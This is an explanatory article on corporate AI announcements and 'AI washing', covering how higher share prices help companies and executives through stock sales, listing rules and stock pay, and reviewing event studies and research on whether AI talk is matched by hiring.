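# Why Companies Announce AI Plans: Share Prices, Stock Pay and Speculation

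## What does a higher share price bring a company and its executives?

Companies with artificial intelligence (AI) plans range from large software firms to Allbirds, a shoe company. A company may announce a plan because it expects the technology to cut costs or win customers. It may also profit from the announcement itself if investors respond by paying more for its shares, and it can keep some of that profit even if the plan fails. Exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI, or its investment in AI, is called AI washing.

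### Shares, market value and news

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, describes it in the glossary entry *Stock* as a claim on a proportional part of the company's assets and profits, usually with a vote on matters such as the election of directors. A company is listed if its shares trade on an exchange such as Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The SEC defines a company's market value, or market capitalization, as the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares outstanding, meaning all the shares investors currently hold. A company with 10 million shares at $2 each has a market value of $20 million.

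Most trading takes place between investors. If an investor buys a share for $2 and later sells it to another investor for $6, the company receives nothing from that sale. A company therefore benefits from a higher price only indirectly, and mostly when it has a use for its own shares.

Investors learn about a company through several channels, and the checks on them differ. A company can publish a press release whenever it likes, but it must file a Form 8-K, a short public report, after certain events, usually within four business days. These events, listed in the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*, include a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, a large acquisition and a delisting notice from an exchange. Many companies publish their quarterly results in a press release and an 8-K together, then hold an earnings call, on which managers present the results and take analysts' questions.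 Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", generally requires a company to give important information to the public at the same time as to market professionals.

A plan to use AI does not require a Form 8-K unless it involves one of those compulsory events, such as a major contract or a purchase. But the form also has an optional "Other Events" item for anything the company thinks important, so managers can put an AI plan into an official filing and largely choose the day.

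The annual report, Form 10-K, comes with more checks. An independent accountant audits its financial statements, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify that the report is accurate, as the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains. The quarterly Form 10-Q is a shorter version. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements in these reports, but the SEC does not vouch for their accuracy. Audited accounts mostly record what a company has already earned, spent or promised, so an AI plan can move the share price for months before any audited figure reflects the plan. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of quarterly, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital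 Formation?* (2026) reported a group of professors' objections in late November, when the change was still only a proposal.

### What the company gains

A higher share price helps a company most directly when it raises money by selling new shares. Each new share reduces the fraction of the company that existing owners hold, which investors call dilution. Suppose the company with 10 million shares needs $10 million.

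| | Selling at $2 | Selling at $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Market value before the sale | $20 million | $60 million |
| New shares needed | 5,000,000 | 1,666,667 |
| Total shares afterwards | 15,000,000 | 11,666,667 |
| Existing owners keep | 66.7% | 85.7% |
| Existing owners give up | 33.3% | 14.3% |

The fraction that existing owners give up equals the money raised divided by the sum of that money and the market value before the sale. This is 10/30 at a share price of $2 and 10/70 at $6.

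Giving up a smaller fraction of the company saves the existing owners money only if the share price is too high. If the business really is worth $60 million, they give up a seventh of a company worth $70 million, including the new cash, and receive $10 million, which is a fair trade. But suppose the business is worth only $20 million and excitement has tripled the price. After the sale, the company is worth $30 million, or about $2.57 a share, and the existing owners' stake has grown from $20 million to $25.7 million. The new investors paid $10 million for shares worth $4.3 million, so the existing owners gained the $5.7 million that the new investors lost.

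A listed company that wants to sell shares during such a rise needs to act quickly, and it can do so through an at-the-market offering, a programme for selling new shares gradually at the current market price. According to Billett, Floros and Garfinkel, the company uses an agent only as a broker, and no bank underwrites the sale. It gives up a bank's marketing and implied endorsement and relies on existing demand for its shares. In return, it can sell at once, spread the sales out, or stop before it reaches the authorized amount. LexisNexis' *Understanding At-the-Market Offerings* points out that the cost of raising money this way moves with the share price, and that a company with thinly traded shares may be unable to use it. News that attracts buyers can raise both the share price and trading volume. LexisNexis also advises companies not to sell while they hold important information that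 the public lacks, which gives them a reason to announce first and sell afterwards.

A small company's share price also limits how much stock it can sell. Companies generally run at-the-market programmes on Form S-3, a short registration form. Mayer Brown's *What's the Deal?* (2020) explains that a company whose outside shareholders hold less than $75 million of its shares may sell no more than a third of that value on the form in any 12 months. If outsiders hold 9 million of the example company's shares, the limit is $6 million at a share price of $2 and $18 million at $6. At $2, the company could not raise its $10 million this way within a year. OTC Markets' *At-the-Market Offerings, Explained* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the SEC proposed widening access to these offerings.

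A higher share price can also make borrowing cheaper. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If the contract sets the exchange price at $2, a $10 million note can turn into 5 million new shares; at $6, it can turn into a third as many. A company also issues fewer shares at a higher price whenever it pays in shares instead of cash. An engineer who wants $30,000 of shares a year receives 15,000 shares at $2 and 5,000 at $6. If a rival's owners will accept $12 million in shares, the company needs 6 million shares to buy it at $2 and 2 million at $6.

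### Staying on the exchange

Exchanges remove companies whose share prices fall too low. Nasdaq's main test, which the SEC restates in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2025), is a closing bid price of at least $1. (The bid is the highest price a buyer is offering.) When a share closes below $1 for 30 business days in a row, Nasdaq notifies the company, which then has 180 calendar days to recover, and some companies can get another 180. The share normally needs to close at $1 or more for only ten business days in a row to pass, though Nasdaq's staff can require a longer period. A fairly brief rise can therefore keep a company listed. If a share closes at 10 cents or less for ten business days in a row, however, Nasdaq suspends trading in it immediately, with no grace period.

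The NYSE applies a similar test to the average closing price over 30 trading days and gives companies six months to recover. From July 1, 2027, it will also suspend any share that closes below 25 cents on a single day, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC Approves NYSE and NYSE American $0.25 Minimum Trading Price* (2026).

A company can meet a minimum share price without good news by doing a reverse stock split, in which it merges, say, every ten shares into one. The price of each share rises roughly tenfold, while the company's market value stays about the same. The NYSE limits how often and how steeply companies may do this, and Lowenstein Sandler warns that a split may itself push the price down. Even so, the option weakens the argument that the $1 rule forces struggling companies to seek publicity.

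A floor on market value would be harder to get around, because a reverse split would not help a company meet it. The company would need investors to value it more highly, or would need to sell them more shares. On July 22, 2026, the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule that would remove any company worth less than $5 million for 30 business days in a row, with no period for recovery (Securities Law Blog, *NASDAQ Approves A Hard $5 Million Market Value Floor For Continued Listing*, 2026). The rule is not yet in effect. Within days, the SEC put the approval on hold after receiving notices that opponents would petition for a review (Ho, *SEC stays controversial Nasdaq $5 million listing rule pending review*, 2026).

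Delisted shares usually continue to trade "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange. According to Securities Law Blog, many funds and brokerages restrict such shares, which leads to immediate selling, and new investors generally want a larger discount. Companies without an exchange listing have largely been unable to use at-the-market offerings, OTC Markets notes, so a company that loses its listing may also lose its easiest way of raising money.

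### What executives gain

Senior executives at listed companies receive much of their pay in forms whose value depends on the share price. The simplest is a grant of shares. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, for a number of years. An option with an exercise price of $2 yields $4 if the executive uses it when the share price is $6, and nothing if the share price is $1.50. A performance award pays out in shares only if the company reaches a target, which may be a profit figure or a share price. With most of these grants, the shares or options become the executive's own only when they vest, and an executive who resigns before then usually forfeits them.

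The largest component of American chief executives' pay was cash in the 1970s, options in the 1980s and 1990s, and performance-based shares in the 2000s, according to *Executive Compensation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017). Bettis, Bizjak and colleagues found in *Performance-Vesting Provisions in Executive Compensation* (2016) that the use of performance awards for top executives at large US companies grew from 20% to 70% between 1998 and 2012.

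Researchers measure an executive's exposure to the share price with delta, the dollar change in the executive's wealth when the price rises by 1%. They add up everything the executive holds, weighting each holding by how much its value moves with the share price. FCLTGlobal's *The CEO Shareholder* gives the formula. Many researchers calculate delta from a database of executive pay, and Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2013) published the data and program for their version in *Calculation of Compensation Incentives and Firm-Related Wealth Using Execucomp*.

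Consider an invented chief executive of the $2 company, who has:

- 300,000 shares that have vested
- 300,000 shares that have not
- 500,000 options with an exercise price of $2.

When the share price rises by a dollar, an option gains less than a dollar because it may still expire worthless. If it gains 70 cents, the 500,000 options gain as much as 350,000 shares would, and with the 600,000 shares, the whole holding gains as much as 950,000 shares. A 1% rise in the share price is 2 cents, so delta, the holding's gain from a 1% rise, is 950,000 × $0.02, or $19,000.

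Delta rises with the share price. At $6 the options are very likely to pay, and each might gain 97 cents for every dollar the share price rises. The holding then moves like 1,085,000 shares, so a 1% rise, or 6 cents, would add about $65,000, which is the delta. The climb from $2 to $6 would add $2.4 million to the value of the shares, and exercising the options at $6 would yield another $2 million. Performance awards make these calculations harder. Bettis and colleagues found that performance conditions significantly affect both the value and the delta of share-based pay. If an award vests only when the share reaches $5, for example, the last few cents of a rise to $5 are worth far more to its holder than the formula for ordinary shares would suggest.

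The executive's gain is only on paper until the shares are sold. The hypothetical chief executive could sell the 300,000 vested shares at $6 for $1.8 million, compared with $600,000 at the old price. The unvested shares can't be sold yet, and if the price has fallen back to $2 by the time they vest, the gain on them will be gone. The company's gain is more secure, because it keeps the $10 million it raised at $6 even if the price later falls.

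Official pay figures can obscure the difference. Hopkins and Lazonick compared two ways of counting the pay of the 500 highest-paid American executives in 2015. The average was $17.1 million using companies' estimates of what share awards were worth, and $32.6 million using the gains executives realized when they exercised options or when shares vested. Share-based pay made up 82% of the larger figure. That figure needs care, because a single year's realized gains can include awards from several earlier years, and a list of the top earners will favour those whose shares had done well. Realized gains can also include shares that executives kept after they vested.

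### Four kinds of AI announcement

Whether an announcement justifies the higher price is a separate question. An invented trucking company can illustrate four cases that are easy to confuse.

| Announcement | What the trucking company does |
|---|---|
| True | It reports that it has bought route-planning software for $1 million and expects to save $3 million, and it has good grounds for the estimate. |
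| Vague | It declares that it is "embracing AI across the business", with no product, budget or date. |
| False | It claims that AI plans its routes, when dispatchers still plan them by hand. |
| True, but about a project not worth doing | It announces a $10 million AI system and really builds it, but the system will save only $4 million. |

AI washing covers false announcements and vague ones that lead investors to believe a company has more AI than it does. But a statement may be vague only because the company made it before settling the details. An accurate announcement of a wasteful project is not AI washing, because everything in it is true. The waste doesn't mean the technology is bad either, since the same system might pay for itself at a company with ten times as many trucks.

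A wasteful project can still benefit the people who own the company when the project is announced. Suppose the business above, worth $20 million before its shares rose to $6, spends the $10 million it raises on a system worth $4 million. The project loses $6 million, leaving the company worth $24 million, or about $2.06 a share. The original owners' stake is now worth $20.6 million, up from $20 million, while the investors who bought the new shares have lost about two thirds of their money. Managers who faithfully serve their existing shareholders could therefore approve such a project, provided that the announcement is what raises the share price.

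That proviso is the first step in a longer chain of causes. A company announces an AI plan, and its share price rises, partly because some investors buy the shares despite doubting the plan. The price stays up long enough for the company to raise money cheaply or save its listing, or for executives to sell their shares. Managers foresee these rewards, so they announce plans they would otherwise have dropped or described more modestly. The plans then deliver less than investors paid for. If the share price drives this behaviour, unlisted companies should show less of it, and an AI developer that goes public should come under new pressure to promote its plans.

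## Do share prices rise when companies announce AI plans?

If the invented trucking company's shares rise 4.2% on the day it announces its route-planning software, the announcement may have caused only part of the rise. The whole market may have gone up too, and some shares move a lot without any news. Economists separate these effects with an event study, which measures how a share price moved around an announcement after subtracting the movement expected from the wider market.

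### How an event study works

The researcher starts by finding out how the share normally behaves. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a paper on companies that became eligible for certain share indexes, follows a common recipe. With the announcement on day 0, the estimation window runs from 250 to 30 trading days earlier. Stopping 30 days short helps keep early leaks of the news out of the estimate. Over that window the researcher fits a straight line between the share's daily return (its percentage gain or loss) and the market's:

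expected return = α + β × market return

Beta (β) measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and alpha (α) is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. If the trucking company has an alpha of 0.02% and a beta of 1.2, its expected return on a day when the market rises 1% is 1.22%.

The researcher then uses the line to estimate the share's expected return for each day of the event window, which often runs from the day before the announcement to the day after. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, and the sum of the abnormal returns over the window is the cumulative abnormal return.

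| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5% | 0.62% | 0.90% | 0.28% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.22% | 4.20% | 2.98% |
| +1 | −0.5% | −0.58% | −1.30% | −0.72% |
| Total | | | | 2.54% |

To judge whether the 2.54% could be due to chance, the researcher looks at how much the share's daily moves differed from the line on ordinary days. Suppose the standard deviation of those differences was 2%. Over three days, chance alone would then produce a standard deviation of about 3.5% (2% times the square root of 3). A result is usually called statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, which here would take a gain or loss of about 6.8%. The trucking company's 2.54% could therefore easily be luck.

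Researchers get around this by averaging many announcements. If 100 companies like this one gained 2.54% on average, the margin of error would be a tenth as wide, and luck would be a very unlikely explanation. This calculation is valid only if the companies' unexplained movements are independent, which is doubtful when several announce in the same week or when one company appears in the sample many times.

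### Results for large companies

Kurter and Bhatti (2025), in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, studied 138 announcements made between 2019 and 2023 by 53 companies in the FTSE 100, an index of large London-listed companies. The average abnormal return on the day of the announcement was 0.114%, which was not statistically significant.

A sample of this size could miss a modest effect. If a FTSE 100 share's daily return typically differs from its expected return by 1.5% (an assumed figure), the true average effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.14% to a rise of about 0.36%. An average rise of 2% or 3% is very unlikely. Even if the 0.114% estimate is accurate, the gain is small. The hypothetical chief executive with a delta of $19,000 would be about $2,200 richer on paper, and a company raising $10 million at $2 a share would issue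 about 5,700 fewer new shares out of 5 million.

Early adopters and companies with high credit ratings did worse than average, with significant losses, and larger companies did worse than smaller ones. Kurter and Bhatti take this as a sign that investors dislike the risk, and as tentative evidence that a company may do better to let others go first and learn from their mistakes.

The results for European companies are slightly worse. Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026), in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, examined 526 announcements between 2015 and 2024 by companies in the STOXX Europe 600 index. The average return over a three-day window was −0.176%, a small but statistically significant fall, equal to about €35 million for a company worth €20 billion. Investors reacted less negatively when an announcement named a specific AI technology or a partnership with AI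 specialists, or came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. References to European regulation such as the AI Act made no significant difference.

The less negative reaction to specific announcements suggests that a company can limit the damage to its share price by giving details, but it doesn't establish that a detailed announcement raises the price. If AI washing with vague claims were the easy way to a higher price, vague announcements should have done better than detailed ones, but they did worse.

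Studies of other markets give little reason to think that Britain and Europe are unusual. *Pengaruh Pengumuman Investasi Artificial Intelligence Terhadap Nilai Pasar Perusahaan* (Cahyadhi, 2026), a master's-level study of 107 Indonesian announcements from 2019 to 2025, found no significant overall effect. According to Camacho's summary, an earlier American study by Lui, Lee and Ngai (2022) found losses at companies with weak information technology or weak finances, and at those outside manufacturing.

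A three-day window would miss a reaction spread over months. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract AI disclosures from the annual reports of roughly 500 large American companies, and classified more than 30,000 job postings to measure AI hiring. They also used adoption scores from Larridin, a company that tracks corporate AI use and collaborated on the study. None of the public signals predicted risk-adjusted share returns over the following four months, according to Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different*. Investors may have already priced in whatever the signals revealed, or the signals may have been of no value to them.

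### Concrete and vague plans in annual reports

Basnet, Elias and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, found a clearer reward, though they asked a different question. They searched the business descriptions in annual reports for 2005 to 2018 from companies in the Russell 3000, an index covering most of the American share market by value. They sorted the AI mentions by hand into "actionable" ones, which set out a concrete plan to use AI, "speculative" ones, which were vague, and "irrelevant" ones, which did not concern the company's own use of AI. About 60% were actionable.

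They measured value with Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. A company's Q rose significantly in the years after its first actionable mention, such as the budgeted routing system in the trucking example. Speculative mentions, such as "embracing AI across the business", and irrelevant ones had no effect. When a company offered nothing concrete but its competitors did, it lost value relative to them.

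It is less clear that the announcements themselves raised companies' values. Companies with actionable mentions went on to spend more on research and file more patents, so investors may have been valuing that work, which they could also learn about from product launches, hiring and sales. Basnet and colleagues interpret the effect as causal. They compare each company with itself over time and check that values were not already diverging beforehand. This accounts for permanent differences between companies, but if a new chief executive brought in AI and also fixed the rest of the business, the gains from those other changes would still be counted as an effect of AI.

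The study covers 2005 to 2018, when few investors were looking for AI shares, so a vague mention of AI was less likely to excite them than it would be today. Its results are good evidence that investors can tell concrete plans from vague ones in calm conditions, but they don't show whether investors still do so in a boom.

### When AI news comes from somewhere else

Share prices can respond strongly to AI news that the company had no part in. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, estimated how much of each American company's work generative AI could affect. After ChatGPT's release, the shares of highly exposed companies outperformed those of less exposed ones by 0.4% a day. Mirova's *Quantifying a firm's AI engagement*, a summary of research by Ante and Saggu, reports that Nasdaq companies classed as AI stocks from the text of their annual reports earned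 abnormal returns of 17.25% over the three months after the launch. Many of these companies presumably wrote about AI because they sold it, so the returns may not have been a reward for having written about it.

More recent model releases have had a similar effect. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares shares that usually move with AI stocks to shares that don't, around releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The AI-sensitive shares did better, and the gap was wider around releases, but an important part of the gap built up gradually between releases.

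AI news can also push share prices down. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes a three-day event study of AI-agent news in early 2026. The sharpest falls, around February 24, were at service companies whose revenue depended on work that AI might speed up. The study is only an exploratory illustration, but it shows why a company might want to present itself as a user of AI before investors decide that AI will hurt its business.

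These swings complicate event studies because the standard method removes the movement of the whole market but not the extra movement of AI shares. If a software company announces an AI product in a week when AI shares beat the market by 2%, researchers may wrongly attribute the 2% to the announcement. This might explain some of the milder reactions that Keil and colleagues found after ChatGPT's release.

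### AI on earnings calls

Companies talk about AI far more than they used to. FactSet, a financial data company, searches for the term "AI" in the earnings call transcripts of companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Butters (2023), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing "AI" on Q2 Earnings Calls*, counted 177 companies that used the term in calls for the second quarter of 2023. The number stayed around 210 for much of 2024, and Butters reported that it was back at 210 for the first quarter of 2025 after a brief rise to 243. The next two counts, both from Butters (2025), were 287 and 306.

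In March 2026, Butters counted 331 S&P 500 earnings calls for the fourth quarter that cited "AI" (*More Than 65% of S&P 500 Earnings Calls for Q4 Cited "AI"*, 2026). For the first quarter of 2026, Butters found the term in 337 of 498 calls, or 68%, a ten-year record (*Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"*, 2026). The share was 97% among information technology companies and 92% among financial companies.

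A search for a term counts product launches, passing remarks, managers' boasts and analysts' worried questions alike. Much of the talk is also about the future. St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) covers about 490,000 earnings calls, in which about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity concern future gains.

FactSet also compares the share prices of companies that mentioned AI with those of companies that didn't. The result changes with the quarter, the starting date and the kind of average, as the figures from Butters (2024) and the two 2026 counts show, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much mentioning AI raises a share price.

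| Calls for | Price change measured | Cited AI | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | Average since June 30, 2024 | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Q2 2024 | Average since December 31, 2023 | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Q4 2025 | Average since September 30, 2025 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Q4 2025 | Average since December 31, 2025 | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| Q1 2026 | Average since March 31, 2026 | 12.7% | 2.6% |
| Q1 2026 | Average since December 31, 2025 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
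| Q1 2026 | Median since December 31, 2025 | 5.5% | 6.2% |

The last two rows cover the same companies over the same months. The average share price change was higher for companies that cited AI, but the median, the change at the company in the middle of the ranking, was slightly lower for them than for the others. A few very large gains can pull the average well above the median. If five shares rise by 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 60%, their average gain is 15.4%, though the middle one rises by only 5%.

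The industries differ as well. Butters (2026), in *Earnings Insight*, reports that the information technology sector rose 29.0% between March 31 and mid-June 2026, while energy fell 8.2%. Technology supplied 71 of the 337 calls that cited AI. If those 71 companies rose by as much as their sector, they contributed about 6 percentage points of the group's 12.7% average, and the other 266 gained about 8%. This estimate is rough because sector figures usually give large companies more weight. Technology companies also had other good news, issuing 42 of the index's 62 forecasts of better-than-expected earnings per share. According to Butters, the pattern reversed from June 30 to early September, when technology rose 3.1% and energy 21.2%, so a comparison covering those months could easily give the opposite result.

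Gains "since December 31" include months of trading before the calls, which took place between mid-March and June, so they can't simply be attributed to what companies said about AI on those calls. For example, a company whose shares have soared because it sells AI chips will naturally talk about AI on its next call.

### Large spending plans

A plan to build data centres commits a company to heavy spending, so it should raise the share price only if investors expect the returns to exceed the cost. If a company announces $10 billion of unexpected spending and investors think the resulting profits are worth $12 billion today, its market value should rise by $2 billion. If they think the profits are worth $7 billion, it should fall by $3 billion.

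In April 2025, City AM reported that Alphabet, Google's owner, was sticking to a plan to spend $75 billion that year despite investors' concerns. In August 2026, *AI成美股盈利增长核心引擎 Q2八成公司EPS正增长*, from the Chinese financial portal 中财网, carried a forecast that AI capital spending would reach $900 billion by the end of the year, 59% of all capital spending by S&P 500 companies.

When the big spenders on AI reported results for the second quarter of 2026, investors rewarded those that could show AI bringing in cash and punished those that couldn't, according to 龙's article *华尔街多头信心大振* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Amazon and Microsoft were the favourable examples because their cloud businesses, which rent out computing power, beat expectations. Meta's shares fell sharply after it gave a disappointing revenue forecast and took some time to start recovering.

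None of these cases shows how investors reacted to a spending plan alone. Amazon and Microsoft also reported strong sales, and Meta's problem was its weak revenue forecast, though weaker revenue makes heavy spending harder to justify. The cases do suggest that by 2026 a large AI budget did not please investors without some sign of income from it.

Analysts disagree about whether that income is reaching most companies. Mark Hackett of Nationwide Funds Group, whom 龙 quotes, argues that for five years AI was a cost to most companies and raised only the giant cloud providers' share prices, but that 2026 was the turning point. The research firm 22V estimated that AI had added about 1.5 percentage points to profit margins. But *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports the bank's finding that the jump in corporate AI spending had not produced a matching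 rise in earnings.

Bank of America figures reported by 中财网 fit the more cautious view. Median earnings per share grew 28% at AI-related companies and 12% at others, and profit margins were widening in technology but hardly anywhere else. Companies that sell AI, or the equipment for it, seem to be collecting much of the money that other companies spend on AI. A rise in a chipmaker's share price after news of an AI order is therefore little guide to how investors would react to a retailer's AI plan.

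### Why the reward is hard to measure

Companies often announce AI plans with their quarterly results, so the share price reacts to both at once. In the second quarter of 2026, those results were unusually good. Companies in a Bloomberg index of AI suppliers beat profit forecasts by 71% on average, compared with 27% for the S&P 500, according to 华尔街见闻's *美股AI相关企业Q2盈利超预期71%，创数十年最强季度纪录*. Profits can also include gains that have little to do with a company's operations. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) attributes a jump in the S&P 500's estimated profit growth, from 38.0% to 47.4% within a week, to valuation gains at Amazon. Researchers can exclude AI announcements that coincide with results, but this discards many of the largest ones.

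Managers also choose whether and when to announce. If they wait for a week when investors are keen on AI, the measured reaction will be better than on a random day. But a manager with bad news coming may announce an AI plan to soften it, which will make the measured reaction worse. Researchers can't observe the plans that companies kept private because they expected investors to dislike them.

If employees or suppliers leak the news and the share price rises 4% in the week before the announcement, a window that opens on day −1 will miss the gain. The researcher can widen the window, but then a larger gain is needed for statistical significance. For the trucking company, an 11-day window would raise the threshold from 6.8% to about 13%. Wider windows can also show whether a gain lasts. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a Chinese study of AI washing, tracks returns for eight quarters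 before and after a company's exposure.

Investors can also anticipate a plan without any leak. Suppose an AI plan would add 5% to a company's value and investors already think it 80% likely. The share price has then already risen by about 4%, so announcing the plan adds only about 1%, while ruling it out lowers the price by about 4%. An event study would find only a small gain from the announcement, even though managers had a strong reason to make it. Two thirds of large American companies discuss AI on their calls, so many investors probably do expect a plan. Basnet and colleagues found relative losses among companies that stayed silent or vague, which is consistent with this and suggests that some managers announce AI plans to avoid a fall in the share price.

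### Which companies have something to gain?

An AI announcement alone does not seem to reliably raise an ordinary large company's share price. The average price changes in Britain and Europe are too close to zero to make issuing new shares a noticeably cheaper way to raise money, or to make executives noticeably richer. Companies with a concrete plan have more reason to expect a rise, at least over several years, but the best evidence for this predates the AI boom and may reflect the value of the AI they later built. AI suppliers' share prices have risen a great deal during the boom, and their profits have also grown rapidly.

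These averages may be a poor guide to very small companies. The FTSE 100, the STOXX Europe 600 and the S&P 500 include no struggling $20 million companies, for which a burst of buying could mean staying listed. Investors weigh a large company's AI plan alongside hundreds of other things, but a tiny company's plan may be the only reason anyone has looked at its shares in months. Kurter and Bhatti found better reactions at smaller companies, but even the smallest company in the FTSE 100 is very large, so their result can't be applied to tiny ones.

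Investors who want to pay only for concrete plans also have to recognise them. On the day of an announcement, a detailed plan that the company will carry out can look much like one it will quietly drop.

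## Do companies do what their AI announcements say?

An AI announcement is partly a prediction of what the company will do. If the invented trucking company tells investors in March that it is building an AI routing system, it should have people working on one by the next spring. Outsiders can rarely check a single case, because companies seldom publish what they spend on AI. Researchers therefore compare many companies' statements with evidence of real projects, such as staff, patents and spending.

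### Measuring talk and walk

In *AI Washing* (2025), Boyuan Li compared what 721 listed US companies said about AI with what they did, quarter by quarter from the start of 2016 to mid-2024. Li left out the information and technology industries to study companies that use AI rather than sell it. Every company in the sample had discussed AI on at least one earnings call.

Li's measure of "talk" comes from the prepared remarks that managers deliver on these calls. For each year, Li used an algorithm that learns which words appear in similar contexts to find the 100 terms closest to "AI". ChatGPT then read the passages containing those terms, and Li kept only the ones about current, in-house AI investment that required AI skills from employees. The score is:

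AI talk = 100 × (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂ + … + s_K n_K) ÷ total words in the transcript

Here n is the number of times a term appears and s is its similarity to "AI". The measure of "walk" comes from employees' online résumés:

AI walk = 100 × AI-related positions this quarter ÷ all positions with a job description last quarter

Suppose the trucking company's transcript has 5,000 words, and its managers say "artificial intelligence" twice and "machine learning" once. If the terms' similarity scores are 0.9 and 0.7, the talk score is 100 × (2 × 0.9 + 0.7) ÷ 5,000, or 0.05. That is about one standard deviation in Li's sample. It is also higher than about 95% of the scores, because at least three quarters of them were zero. If four of the company's 1,000 positions involve AI, its walk score is 0.4, which is about average. One standard deviation of the walk score is about 12 positions per 1,000.

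### Does AI hiring follow AI talk?

Companies that talk more about AI employ more AI staff. In Li's data, companies that talked about AI one standard deviation more had about 1.4 more AI positions per 1,000 a year later. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024) similarly reports that companies with more AI-skilled employees were more likely to discuss AI, and that those that discussed it had faster growth in sales and employment afterward.

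But large, rich companies tend to do more of everything, including talking about AI and hiring for it, so Li compared each company with itself over time. A company that talked more than usual about AI did not go on to employ significantly more AI staff in any of the next eight quarters. After one year, the margin of error rules out a rise of more than about 0.16 positions per 1,000. ChatGPT decided which passages counted toward the talk score, and errors in that score could still hide part of a real effect.

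Before 2019, companies did follow through. More talk led to significantly more AI staff at five of the eight intervals, but at none afterwards. This contrast is less certain than the main result because the data start in 2016 and the method looks back two years, so the earliest staffing figures it can use are from 2018. Li also reports no formal test of the difference between the periods.

Another weakness of the July 2025 version as a test of promises is that it kept only statements about current investment. Li's updated *AI Washing*, a 2026 conference poster, instead counts statements about plans for future in-house AI development. A company's past talk of such plans still did not predict a larger AI workforce there. Li also found 246 cases between 2016 and mid-2022 in which a company talked about its AI plans and then hired no AI workers for two years.

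Résumés don't show the AI that a company buys. If the trucking company pays $1 million for route-planning software, its dispatchers' job descriptions may not mention AI. Li tried to allow for this by dropping passages about outsourcing or collaboration, but a manager may say "we are investing in AI to plan our routes" without mentioning the supplier. An honest announcement of a good purchase would then count as talk without action. This problem has probably grown now that a company can rent a language model without hiring specialists, which could explain part of the change after 2019.

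Li's patent results show that the résumé measure, "walk", captures real technical work. A one-standard-deviation increase in walk was associated with roughly 25% more AI patents in the next quarter, while the same increase in talk was associated with about 3% fewer. Most companies that use AI have no reason to patent any, so Li's evidence is strong for companies that claim to be building AI but weak for those that buy it.

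### How investors treated talk without hiring

Li next examined share prices around earnings announcements. Companies that talked about AI one standard deviation more (two or three extra mentions in the trucking example) had a cumulative abnormal return about 0.25% higher over three days. A company's AI workforce was not significantly related to this return.

The July text gives this gain as "0.25 basis point", which must be a mistake for 0.25%. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so the gain would be only 0.0025%. Shares often move by several percent around earnings announcements, so about 18,000 observations are far too few to measure such a small effect with the precision Li reports. The poster also gives the gain in percent, as 0.2%.

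Li measured returns over longer periods separately for companies that had some AI staff during the following year and those that had none. The table shows the estimated return associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in talk about AI, after adjusting for size, profitability and other characteristics.

| Days after the announcement | Some AI staff in the next year | No AI staff in the next year | Difference |
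|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.13% | −0.13% |
| 180 | 0.87% | −0.01% | −0.88% |
| 270 | 1.47% | −0.57% | −2.04% |
| 360 | 1.39% | −1.16% | −2.56% |

Investors appear to have penalised unsupported talk, but slowly. The difference is statistically significant only at 270 and 360 days, and only after adjusting for company characteristics.

The abstract attributes better long-run share performance only to walk, which doesn't fit these figures well. Talk was still associated with a positive return after a year at companies that had AI staff, although that estimate is only marginally significant. The estimates for walk also changed between versions. A one-standard-deviation increase was associated with a return about 25% higher after 360 days in the July 2025 version, and 9.3% higher after 12 months on the poster. Few companies' AI workforces change by that much, so neither number describes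 a typical company.

Timing makes the penalty hard to interpret. Li identified unsupported talk by looking at the year after the call, which overlaps with the period over which the returns accumulate. If a company loses its main customer two months after promising an AI team, it may cancel the team and its shares may fall. Li would count the fall as a penalty for AI washing, even though the managers had meant what they said. The results table also dates talk one quarter before the returns. If that label is accurate, the three-day gain came with the following quarter's results and was not an immediate reaction to the talk.

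Even at face value, the short-run reward is small. The hypothetical chief executive with a delta of $19,000 would gain about $4,800 on paper.

### Who talks more without hiring more?

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave companies a reason to talk about AI whether or not their own plans had changed. Li used the release to test whether executives whose wealth depended more on the share price responded differently, comparing companies in the top fifth by chief executive's delta with those in the bottom fifth, before and after.

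After ChatGPT's release, talk about AI rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more in the top group than in the bottom group. The top group's AI workforce did not grow significantly more than the bottom group's after adjustment for company characteristics, and grew only slightly more without adjustment. The two groups had followed similar trends in the year before the release, and the gap became clear two quarters after it.

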